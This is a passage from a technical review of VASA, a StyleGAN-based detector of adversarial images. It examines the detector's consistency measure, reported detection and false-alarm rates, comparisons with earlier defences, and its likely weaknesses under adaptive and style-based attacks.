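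Logistic regression finds whatever separates the two halves of the data, which may include more than the smile. If the smiling people in the collection also tend to be younger, moving a face along the axis may make it look slightly younger too. The defender must also pick an attribute that doesn't affect the right answer, so smiling is a reasonable choice for a classifier of identity but useless for a classifier of expressions.

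### The consistency value

VASA classifies each of $m$ edited copies and computes the share that receive the same label as the input. With $C$ for the classifier, this consistency value is

$$c(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i)=C(x)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels agree and 0 if they don't. If 30 of 200 copies keep the input's label, the consistency value is 0.15. With a threshold of 0.9, VASA rejects the image. A clean photograph for which 196 copies agree has a value of 0.98 and passes. Wang and colleagues found that clean images typically scored close to 1 and adversarial ones below 0.2, so thresholds over a wide range would separate most of them.

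Wang and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images. The defender computes the consistency value of each of 2,000 clean validation images and chooses a share $\rho$ of them that must pass. With $\rho$ at 99.9%, the threshold may reject at most two of the 2,000. Confusingly, the paper sometimes calls $\rho$ the consistency threshold, although $\rho$ is a share of images and the threshold is a share of copies. Lowering $\rho$ raises the threshold, so VASA catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images.

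VASA's threshold depends only on how clean images behave. This is an advantage over the rotation detector, which is trained on C&W images and might not detect other kinds of attack.

### How much of the effect comes from style

An adversarial image can get a low consistency value in two ways. The change of style may disturb a fragile false label, as Wang and colleagues intend. But the generator may also have failed to reproduce the adversarial noise, leaving the copies as clean pictures of the right person. Every copy would then disagree with the false label, even without a style change such as a smile.

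Some of the published examples look like the second case. Wang and colleagues show a face that several attacks had moved from class 0, the correct label, to class 2. For the iterative attacks, all the edited copies returned to class 0, which the researchers attribute to the reconstruction. For the other attacks, only some did. If the style change were causing the errors, at least some copies would probably end up in other classes.

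Copies made with a shift of zero would separate the effect of the style shift from that of reconstruction, since they differ from the input only by reconstruction. The smallest shift limit for which Wang and colleagues quote a result is 10% of the attribute's spread, and VASA already catches more than 85% of adversarial examples at that limit. If reconstruction alone caught nearly as many, VASA would resemble MagNet's second detector, with a much better generator in place of the autoencoder.

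The choice of classifier could also matter. The 2020 version describes an attacker who targets one classifier and knows nothing about the one that labels the copies. If these are different networks, an adversarial image may get a low value simply because it doesn't fool the second one. The formulas in the revised version avoid this problem by using the same classifier for the input and its copies.

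### Detection rates

Wang and colleagues tested VASA on MNIST digits, LSUN images of cats (256 by 256 pixels) and cars (512 by 512), and faces (1024 by 1024) from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits. For each dataset, they trained the autoencoder on 20,000 clean images and tested the detector on 5,000 clean images and 5,000 adversarial ones that had fooled the classifier. The undefended classifiers were 99.4% accurate on digits, 98.2% on cats and cars, and 94.7% on faces.

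The attacks were standard. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by the same amount, $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. For faces, $\varepsilon$ was 0.05, or about 13/255. Iterative attacks repeat this in smaller steps, and their total change was limited to 0.01 in $L_\infty$ norm or 0.5 in $L_2$ norm. DeepFool estimates the nearest decision boundary and moves the image just across it. C&W was the most successful, fooling the classifier on every image.

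VASA detected nearly 100% of adversarial digits for all these attacks, including 99.6% for C&W. On faces, it detected more than 90% for every attack, with C&W lowest at about 92%. Results for cats and cars were similar to those for faces. Wang and colleagues also set the detection threshold using FGSM images and then tested it on PGD images. Detection fell from 99% to 95% on digits and from 90% to almost 85% on faces.

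The false-alarm rate for faces is unclear. The revised version reports the 92% detection rate with a $\rho$ of 99.3% and a rejection rate of 0.07%. If 99.3% of clean images pass, the rejection rate is 0.7%, ten times as high. The earlier version gives only the 99.3%, so the 0.07% is probably a mistake in the revision.

When attacks are rare, a tenfold difference in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the share of flagged images that are attacks. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploaded photographs are adversarial and VASA detects 92 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, it also flags about 700 clean photographs, so about one in nine flagged images is an attack. With a rate of 0.07%, it flags about 70 clean photographs, and more than half of the flagged images are attacks.

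The figures for digits changed in a similar way. The 2020 version reports 99.6% detection, with 99.9% of clean images passing, at a $\rho$ of 99.9%. The revised version reports the same two results at a $\rho$ of 99.99% and a rejection rate of 0.01%. But 2,000 validation images are too few to establish that rate, because 0.01% of them is a fifth of an image. Even if the defender accepts all 2,000, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. The 5,000 clean test images are also too few to confirm a rate of 0.01%, which would amount to half an image.

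The false alarm rate may be higher for faces. In a comparison with adversarial training, Wang and colleagues report that VASA was 90.9% accurate on clean faces. If that figure counts wrongly rejected images as errors, the false alarm rate was closer to 9%. Some of the errors may be the classifier's own, since it mislabelled 5.3% of clean faces without any defence.

When VASA wrongly rejects a clean image, a system could still classify VASA's reconstruction of it. Wang and colleagues report that nearly all of these images got the correct label once reconstructed. This rests on few cases, because VASA wrongly rejected only 0.7% of the 5,000 test faces, or 35 images.

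### Comparison with MagNet and Defense-GAN

In the revised version, Wang and colleagues compare VASA with earlier defences on what they describe as the same test data. They label all the figures as percentage accuracy.

| Attack | Images | No defence | VASA | Defense-GAN | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Digits | 91.2 | 100 | 83.2 | 74.6 |
| FGSM | Faces | 25.6 | 99.9 | 32.1 | 59.2 |
| C&W | Digits | 0 | 99.9 | 80.1 | 19.6 |
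| C&W | Faces | 0 | 92.9 | 28.2 | 40.5 |
| DeepFool | Digits | 19.1 | 99.6 | 81.1 | 49.4 |
| DeepFool | Faces | 2.1 | 93.8 | 30.1 | 53.4 |

The first row is strange because adding MagNet apparently lowers the classifier's accuracy on FGSM digits from 91.2% with no defence to 74.6%. The columns probably measure different things. VASA is a detector, so its figure is presumably the share of adversarial images it rejects. The test set for detection contained only images that had fooled the classifier, so the undefended accuracy on it would be zero, and the "no defence" column must come from some other set. Defense-GAN's figures may be the share of images it classified correctly, which is a harder task than rejection because a detector that rejected everything would score 100% on adversarial images.

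The MagNet figures are also much lower than those in MagNet's own paper. On digits, Meng and Chen report 100% for FGSM, 99.5% for C&W with the $L_2$ norm and 99.4% for DeepFool, while Wang and colleagues report 74.6%, 19.6% and 49.4% for the same defence. The attacks can't have been much stronger, because the undefended accuracies are almost the same in both papers. Meng and Chen's are 91.1%, 0% and 19.1%, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 for FGSM. Either Wang and colleagues' version of MagNet worked poorly or they counted successes differently. Meng and Chen count an image if MagNet rejects it or classifies it correctly, and counting only one of these would give a lower figure.

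Defense-GAN also does worse in the table than in its own paper. Samangouei and colleagues report between 95.6% and 98.9% on digits under FGSM with $\varepsilon$ at 0.3, sixty times the 0.005 that Wang and colleagues list. Under C&W they report 91.6% to 98.9%. So on digits the older defences probably do nearly as well as VASA against attackers who don't know about them, and the large gaps in the table are not good evidence of progress.

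The gaps on faces are more believable. Samangouei and colleagues tested their method on gender classification with faces of 64 by 64 pixels. Accuracy under C&W was between 75% and 82%, well below the figures for digits. A small GAN would have much more trouble reproducing a face of 1024 by 1024 pixels closely enough to preserve the person's identity, and StyleGAN2 is far better at this. VASA's main contribution was probably to bring this kind of detection to large, detailed photographs.

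Wang and colleagues also found that VASA beat the rotation detector and another multi-copy method on both digits and faces. They trained those two on C&W images and tested them on DeepFool, but trained VASA only on clean images. VASA's lead over adversarial training was even larger, at 90% to 12% on unseen attacks on faces. But the adversarially trained classifier was a weak baseline, because it had trained on single-step FGSM images instead of the PGD images used in the standard recipe of Mądry and colleagues.

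### Shift size and number of copies

A larger shift makes both clean and adversarial images less consistent. With $\eta$ at 10%, VASA caught more than 85% of adversarial examples and passed more than 99% of clean images for every dataset and attack tested. The default of 25% caught more. Beyond some point, the labels of clean images also start to change, and the defender must lower the threshold to avoid rejecting them, which lets more attacks through. A shift large enough to turn a smile into a scowl may also change features that identify the face.

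More copies make the consistency value more precise. Suppose a clean face would keep its label in 97% of all permitted shifts, and the threshold is 0.9. With ten random copies, VASA would reject the face about 3.5% of the time, because two or more copies would get a different label. With 200 copies, it would reject the face only if fewer than 180 kept the label, which is extremely unlikely because the expected number is 194. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 copies in most tests but found that 200 were enough to detect at least 90% of adversarial faces, averaged over the attacks.

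Extra copies along one axis can't help with every error. If an adversarial image keeps its false label however much the person smiles, adding more copies that vary only the smile won't reveal the attack. Copies along several axes might, and VASA can use them, but Wang and colleagues used a single axis because it already worked well.

### What a check costs

Wang and colleagues timed VASA on a laptop with an 8-gigabyte graphics card, using faces reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. Generating 200 copies took about 0.12 seconds per face, compared with 0.026 seconds for one pass through an adversarially trained classifier.

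The time of 0.12 seconds for 200 copies almost certainly leaves out the 700 refinement steps. It works out to 0.6 milliseconds per copy. Each refinement step also has to generate an image, so 700 steps at that speed would take 0.42 seconds before counting the gradients, which usually take longer to compute than the image itself. The steps must also run one after another, while the copies can run in parallel. Defense-GAN, which also searches for a code by gradient descent, needed up to 0.8 seconds to reconstruct one small digit on a single graphics card. A full check of a new photograph with VASA would probably take seconds at least, and longer at 1024 by 1024 pixels. That may be acceptable for checking a passport photograph but not for a camera in a moving car.

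Wang and colleagues also claim that VASA takes less work than adversarial training. They report that preparing one edited copy takes 0.5% as much work as preparing one adversarial example, but with 200 copies per image, the work per image is about the same. VASA still saves work overall because it needs copies of only 2,000 validation images to set its threshold, whereas adversarial training needs new attacks throughout training.

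Training the autoencoder takes more computing time than any other step. On eight data-centre graphics cards, it took six days for faces at full resolution, four days for images of 512 by 512 pixels and three for 256 by 256. A model trained on one collection of faces should work for others, but cats, cars and digits each needed their own model. The underlying idea can also be applied beyond images. *Detection of on-manifold adversarial attacks via latent space transformation* (Al-Fawa'reh, Abu-khalaf and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to records of network traffic. The paper's method transforms the latent code and flags an input by how much its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, changes.

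## What the detector misses or has not been tested on

The detection rates above were measured on attacks designed without knowledge of VASA. An attacker who knows about VASA can design an adaptive attack, one made to get past a specific defence, by looking for an image that fools the classifier and keeps its false label in the edited copies. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, say that anyone proposing a defence must attempt such an attack on it.

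### VASA under adaptive attack

Wang and colleagues ran adaptive attacks, but mainly on a different detector from the one behind their main results. The main detector compares the consistency value with a threshold. For the adaptive tests, they replaced the threshold with small neural networks, one for each class. Each network takes a list with a 1 for every edited copy that keeps the input's label and a 0 for every copy that doesn't, and predicts whether the input is genuine. They trained the networks on adversarial examples, including some designed to fool the networks themselves, so this version loses the threshold's main advantage of needing only clean images.

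When the attacker had full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector, this version detected more than 98% of adversarial digits with a false-alarm rate below 10%, and more than 80% of adversarial faces with a false-alarm rate below 20%. Another test on faces used an attack that averages over the defence's random choices, as expectation over transformation averages over camera angles. The attack succeeded less than 20% of the time, while with the same budget it succeeded about 99% of the time against an undefended model.

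Wang and colleagues add that getting past VASA took four times as much memory. The extra memory is a weak defence, since Athalye and colleagues point out that robustness does not increase when an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. With a success rate near 20%, an attacker who can choose among many photographs would need about five attempts on average.

The false-alarm rate on faces is a more immediate problem. Suppose one in 1,000 uploaded photographs is adversarial, so that 100,000 uploads contain 100 attacks. With 80% detection and 20% false alarms, VASA flags 80 attacks and 19,980 clean photographs. Only about 0.4% of the alarms are correct:

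$$\frac{80}{80+19{,}980}\approx 0.004.$$

If about one input in 1,000 is an attack, the figures for digits imply that about 1% of alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at 80% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%. The published rates are only limits (detection "over 80%", false alarms "under 20%"), so the true rates may be somewhat better, but 0.08% is 250 times lower than the false-alarm limit. Even if attacks were common, a system that rejects up to one honest user in five would be hard to deploy.

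### Randomness and hidden gradients

Wang and colleagues attribute VASA's resistance to randomness. Each edited copy gets a random shift along the style axis, and the generator adds random noise. They argue that this breaks the connection between the input and the gradient an attacker would follow. In their view, older random defences failed because they randomised the pixels, where attackers could still estimate the gradient.

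Athalye and colleagues had already warned against relying on this. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that make the gradient useless to an attacker while the adversarial examples still exist. They describe three causes, and VASA's design seems to include all of them:

- Some steps have no useful gradient. VASA's votes are all 0 or 1, so a tiny change to the image usually changes none of them.
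- Random choices make the gradient differ from one run to the next.
- Long chains of repeated computation make gradients vanish or explode, and VASA refines each latent code over 700 steps.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, whose designers all claimed they could withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye's team broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had said it was "computationally impossible" to attack over many more of the random choices. An attack that averaged over a sample of them reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

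VASA's randomness may also be weaker than it sounds, because it averages its result over many copies. If an image keeps its label in 90% of all permitted shifts, its consistency value over 1,000 copies will typically differ from 0.9 by only about one percentage point, so the attacker faces nearly the same test each time. Wang and colleagues found that adding copies improved detection of adaptive attacks, which they attribute to greater uncertainty. But adding copies makes the result less random, so the improvement more likely comes from measuring consistency more accurately.

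If the detector used only a few copies, its result would stay unpredictable, but an attacker could resubmit the same image until it passed. With ten copies and a threshold of 0.9, an image that keeps its false label in 60% of shifts would pass about once in 22 attempts. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar weakness in another randomised defence, which mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time.

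It is also unclear how strong the adaptive attacks on VASA were. An exact attack would have to repeat the 700-step refinement every time it changed the image. Over 2,000 attack steps, the default for faces, that is 1.4 million passes through the generator per image, which would take at least 14 minutes at the speed Wang and colleagues report for edited copies. They do not explain how the attack handled this computation, or how it obtained a gradient from votes of 0 and 1. They probably used an approximation, and a poor one would make the detector look stronger than it is.

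Some signs can reveal a weak attack. For example, if an attack still fails when it may change the pixels without limit, the fault is probably in the attack. Wang and colleagues report that larger changes help attackers get past VASA, which is mildly reassuring about the attacks they used. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat five such signs as a sufficient test, although a defence can rely on obfuscated gradients without showing those signs.

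### Earlier detectors that failed adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 defences they studied, even though the designers had already tested nearly all of them against adaptive attacks. Some of these defences closely resemble VASA.

Roth and colleagues' noise-based detector had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, but it caught none of the images that Tramèr and colleagues built to evade it. They noticed that C&W stops just past the decision boundary, so noise easily changes the label, while PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident. They therefore built images whose scores resembled those of clean images and whose labels survived the noise. Roth and colleagues had tested an attack that averaged over the noise, but its objective still produced abnormal confidence. The averaging attack on VASA could have the same flaw, so its success rate of under 20% may understate what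 a better attack could achieve.

VASA's scheme of one network per class comes from another of the 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to hold, but then found a flaw in the designers' own attack. Once that attack had fooled the classifier, it raised the score of whichever network already scored the image highest, excluding the network for the true class. But the image only needs a high score from the network for the class that the classifier predicts. If the classifier labels a picture of person A as person B, raising the score of the network for person C does not help the attack.

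Correcting this flaw reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another. Wang and colleagues attacked VASA with almost the same objective, including the flawed step. A corrected attack would probably lower VASA's detection rates too, but the size of the drop is hard to predict because the two detectors take different inputs.

Wang and colleagues write in their conclusion that "without stronger justification or proof" they cannot rule out future attacks that defeat VASA.

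### What a style attack might do

All the attacks in VASA's evaluation, including the adaptive ones, add pixel noise. Wang and colleagues also assume noise when they explain why VASA should work. They describe adversarial changes as unstructured and argue that such changes do not follow the distribution of genuine images. They cite Song and colleagues' generated images as a threat to adversarial training, and attacks that bend an image as a threat to rotation-based detectors, but they did not test VASA on either.

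We can therefore only infer how a style attack would affect VASA. The effect depends on whether the false label survives both the reconstruction and the style shift.

Reconstruction removes whatever the generator cannot reproduce. A generator trained on portraits is unlikely to reproduce faint noise designed to fool a classifier, but it can reproduce different hair colours, makeup and lighting because its training portraits vary in these ways. Poursaeed and colleagues' attack makes its faces with StyleGAN, so a similar generator could in principle reproduce them closely enough that the classifier would still mislabel them.

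Athalye and colleagues showed this problem with Defense-GAN, which also replaces an input with a generated image. They found adversarial digits among the generator's own outputs, and a perfect reconstruction would leave such digits unchanged. But Defense-GAN's search reconstructs images imperfectly, which disturbed these digits. The researchers' best attack on the complete defence succeeded only 45% of the time. VASA's imperfect inversion might give it some protection too.

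Stranger styles could be easier to detect. If an attacker turned a face purple, the generator might redraw it in more ordinary colours, which could restore the right label and lead the detector to flag the image. But VASA refines the latent code to match the input's pixels, so it may reproduce even an unusual colour cast fairly well.

If the classifier still assigns the false label after reconstruction, detection depends on the style shift. Suppose the false label scores higher than the true one by some margin, a shift of $\gamma$ along the smile axis changes that margin by $\gamma$, and the shifts are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5.

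| Lead of the false label | Copies that keep it | Result with a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60% | Rejected |
| 0.30 | 80% | Rejected |
| 0.45 | 95% | Accepted |
| 0.60 | 100% | Accepted |

A style change easily flips the label of an adversarial image just past the decision boundary, but not of one far past it. Distance from the boundary has the same effect on a clean photograph's correct label. The consistency value measures how stable a label is along one style axis, so it can't confirm that the label is correct.

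VASA might catch many style attacks as originally published, because several of them, including ColorFool and the StyleGAN attack, stop soon after the classifier makes a mistake. An attacker could continue the search, perhaps without knowing about the detector. Athalye and colleagues found that a detector based on an input's distance from its neighbours missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker did not know about the detector. Roth and colleagues' detector similarly missed the feature-space attack.

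VASA is also hard to test on most style attacks because it needs a generator for each kind of subject, and many of the attacks used varied ImageNet photographs or traffic signs. Faces would be the easiest to start with, since researchers have already made adversarial faces with StyleGAN.

### How much does reconstruction explain?

If VASA detects noise attacks mainly through the style shift, it could still catch style attacks that stay close to a decision boundary. If it relies mainly on reconstruction, it would be much worse at detecting attacks that use any style its generator can reproduce.

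The results on PGD and similar attacks point towards reconstruction as the explanation. If PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident, a slightly broader smile should rarely change the label, yet VASA still caught most of the attacked images. Wang and colleagues observe that reconstruction restores the correct image more easily at low resolution. This would fit VASA's higher detection rates on digits, though digits differ from faces in many other ways.

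Tests of purification show more directly what survives when a generative model redraws an image. DiffPure, a purification defence, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) reports that DiffPure noticeably weakened a pixel-noise attack but had little effect on two attacks that generate their images with diffusion models. Some images from one of these two attacks appeared to have changed in meaning, so they may not be valid adversarial examples.

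Jiang and colleagues report that Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) fooled a classifier protected by DiffPure 63.7% of the time. The same classifier misclassified 15.4% of unaltered images, so the attack raised its error rate by about 48 percentage points. The increase for ordinary classifiers was about 52 points, which means that DiffPure's redrawing of the images removed little of the attack's effect.

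These results support the idea that generated attacks survive reconstruction, but they do not test VASA. StyleGAN2 produces a narrower range of images than a diffusion model. DiffPure's tests also count any wrong label as a success for the attacker, so if reconstruction turned one wrong label into another, DiffPure would fail but VASA would detect the inconsistency.

### Detectors tested on generated attacks

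The best evidence that a detector can work beyond ordinary noise comes from another team's paper, *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The method trains a network to recognise artificial noise. It measures the average and spread of the noise from a simple attack, FGSM, then varies these statistics at random to produce many kinds of noise. It adds this noise to half of the training images, mostly along edges in prominent parts of the picture, and the network learns to tell the two halves apart. The detector doesn't need access to the model under attack.

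Wang, Li and colleagues tested the detector and three others on attacks it had not trained on. SPAD also learns from artificially disturbed images, and EPSAD uses a diffusion model to judge whether an image is natural. DIRE, designed to recognise synthetic images, measures how closely a diffusion model can reconstruct an input. The table gives each detector's AUC on ImageNet photographs; an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

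| Attack | Tool used | Perturbation Forgery | SPAD | EPSAD | DIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Gradients alone | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.999 | not given |
| M3D | GAN | 0.936 | 0.898 | 0.727 | 0.913 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 0.922 | 0.886 | 0.470 | 0.910 |
| Diff-PGD | Diffusion model | 0.922 | 0.888 | 0.151 | 0.914 |

EPSAD is the best of these detectors on PGD but by far the worst on the diffusion-based attacks. Its AUC of 0.151 on Diff-PGD means it usually rated the attacked image as more natural than a real photograph. This may be because a diffusion model had redrawn the attacked images, which made them score as especially natural under the diffusion model EPSAD uses. VASA could have the same problem with faces generated by StyleGAN.

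An AUC of 0.922 is good for research but modest for everyday use. If the scores for clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 64% of attacks while falsely flagging 5% of clean images, or about 38% while falsely flagging 1%.

DiffAttack and Diff-PGD, as usually applied, are also meant to hide their changes, so they are poor examples of style attacks. The closest examples in these tests are Adv-Makeup and AMT-GAN, which alter the makeup on a face. Perturbation Forgery had an AUC of 0.976 on Adv-Makeup and 0.922 on AMT-GAN. SPAD scored 0.966 and 0.897, while the other three detectors tested on makeup scored between 0.53 and 0.88. Some detectors can therefore recognise at least one kind of style attack when the attacker isn't trying to evade them.

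The detector probably would not work as well on attacks that recolour a whole picture. When Wang, Li and colleagues stopped concentrating the training noise along edges, the AUC fell to 0.523 on DiffAttack and 0.555 on Diff-PGD. The detector seems to rely on local disturbances around edges, and a smooth change of hue may leave few of them. The tests did not include the hue and saturation shift, cAdv, ColorFool or Natural Color Fool. For strong recolourings, a general model such as GPT-4o may be a better first filter.

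Wang, Li and colleagues also tested their detector against attackers who knew about it, but only with pixel noise on CIFAR-10. Its AUC was between 0.90 and 0.92, compared with more than 0.99 against unaware attackers. The attack gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. Tramèr and colleagues warn that attacks that combine two goals in this way often need careful tuning, so a better attack might lower the AUC further.

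*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a more recent detector that uses CLIP. The detector compares an image with many general text prompts and looks for unusual patterns in CLIP's responses, including how stable they are when the image changes slightly. The tests covered noise attacks, spatial attacks, and attackers who knew about the detector. It distinguished attacked images well when it had trained on the same attack, and kept much of this ability on unfamiliar attacks.

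### A warning from detectors of synthetic images

Detectors that depend on reconstruction error are easy to attack. This is a concern for adding the error to VASA, which DIRE's results in the table might suggest and the VASA researchers propose as future work. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested DIRE and two similar methods, LaRE² and AEROBLADE, on their original task of telling synthetic images from photographs. They trained each method separately on images from each of four generators, giving 12 detectors. Under a white-box attack with pixel changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell to nearly 0%.

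The attack also worked on detectors that the attacker couldn't inspect. When the surrogate and the target used different methods and training data, average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%. Half the test images were real and half were synthetic, so this is about what guessing would achieve. The detectors tended to put all the images in one category.

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports similar failures with smaller changes. Three detectors generally fell to an AUC of 0.5 or below once the attacker could change pixel values by 3/255 or 4/255. The researchers generated the altered images without using the detector under attack.

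Standard defences helped little. Jiang, Yi and colleagues found that cleaning the images with a diffusion model also erased the small differences the detectors rely on, which reduced accuracy on unaltered images to between 51% and 63%. Adversarial training left DIRE with at most 3.4% accuracy under attack. It worked better for LaRE², whose accuracy ranged from 23% to 90%, depending on the generator.

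These studies do not show that VASA would fail in the same way. Jiang, Yi and colleagues attribute the failures to reconstruction errors so small that faint noise can overwhelm them. VASA instead counts labels, which may be harder to disturb. But the researchers also calculated gradients through a diffusion model's many inversion steps without needing much memory, so a long and complicated reconstruction may give VASA less protection from adaptive attacks than its designers expect.
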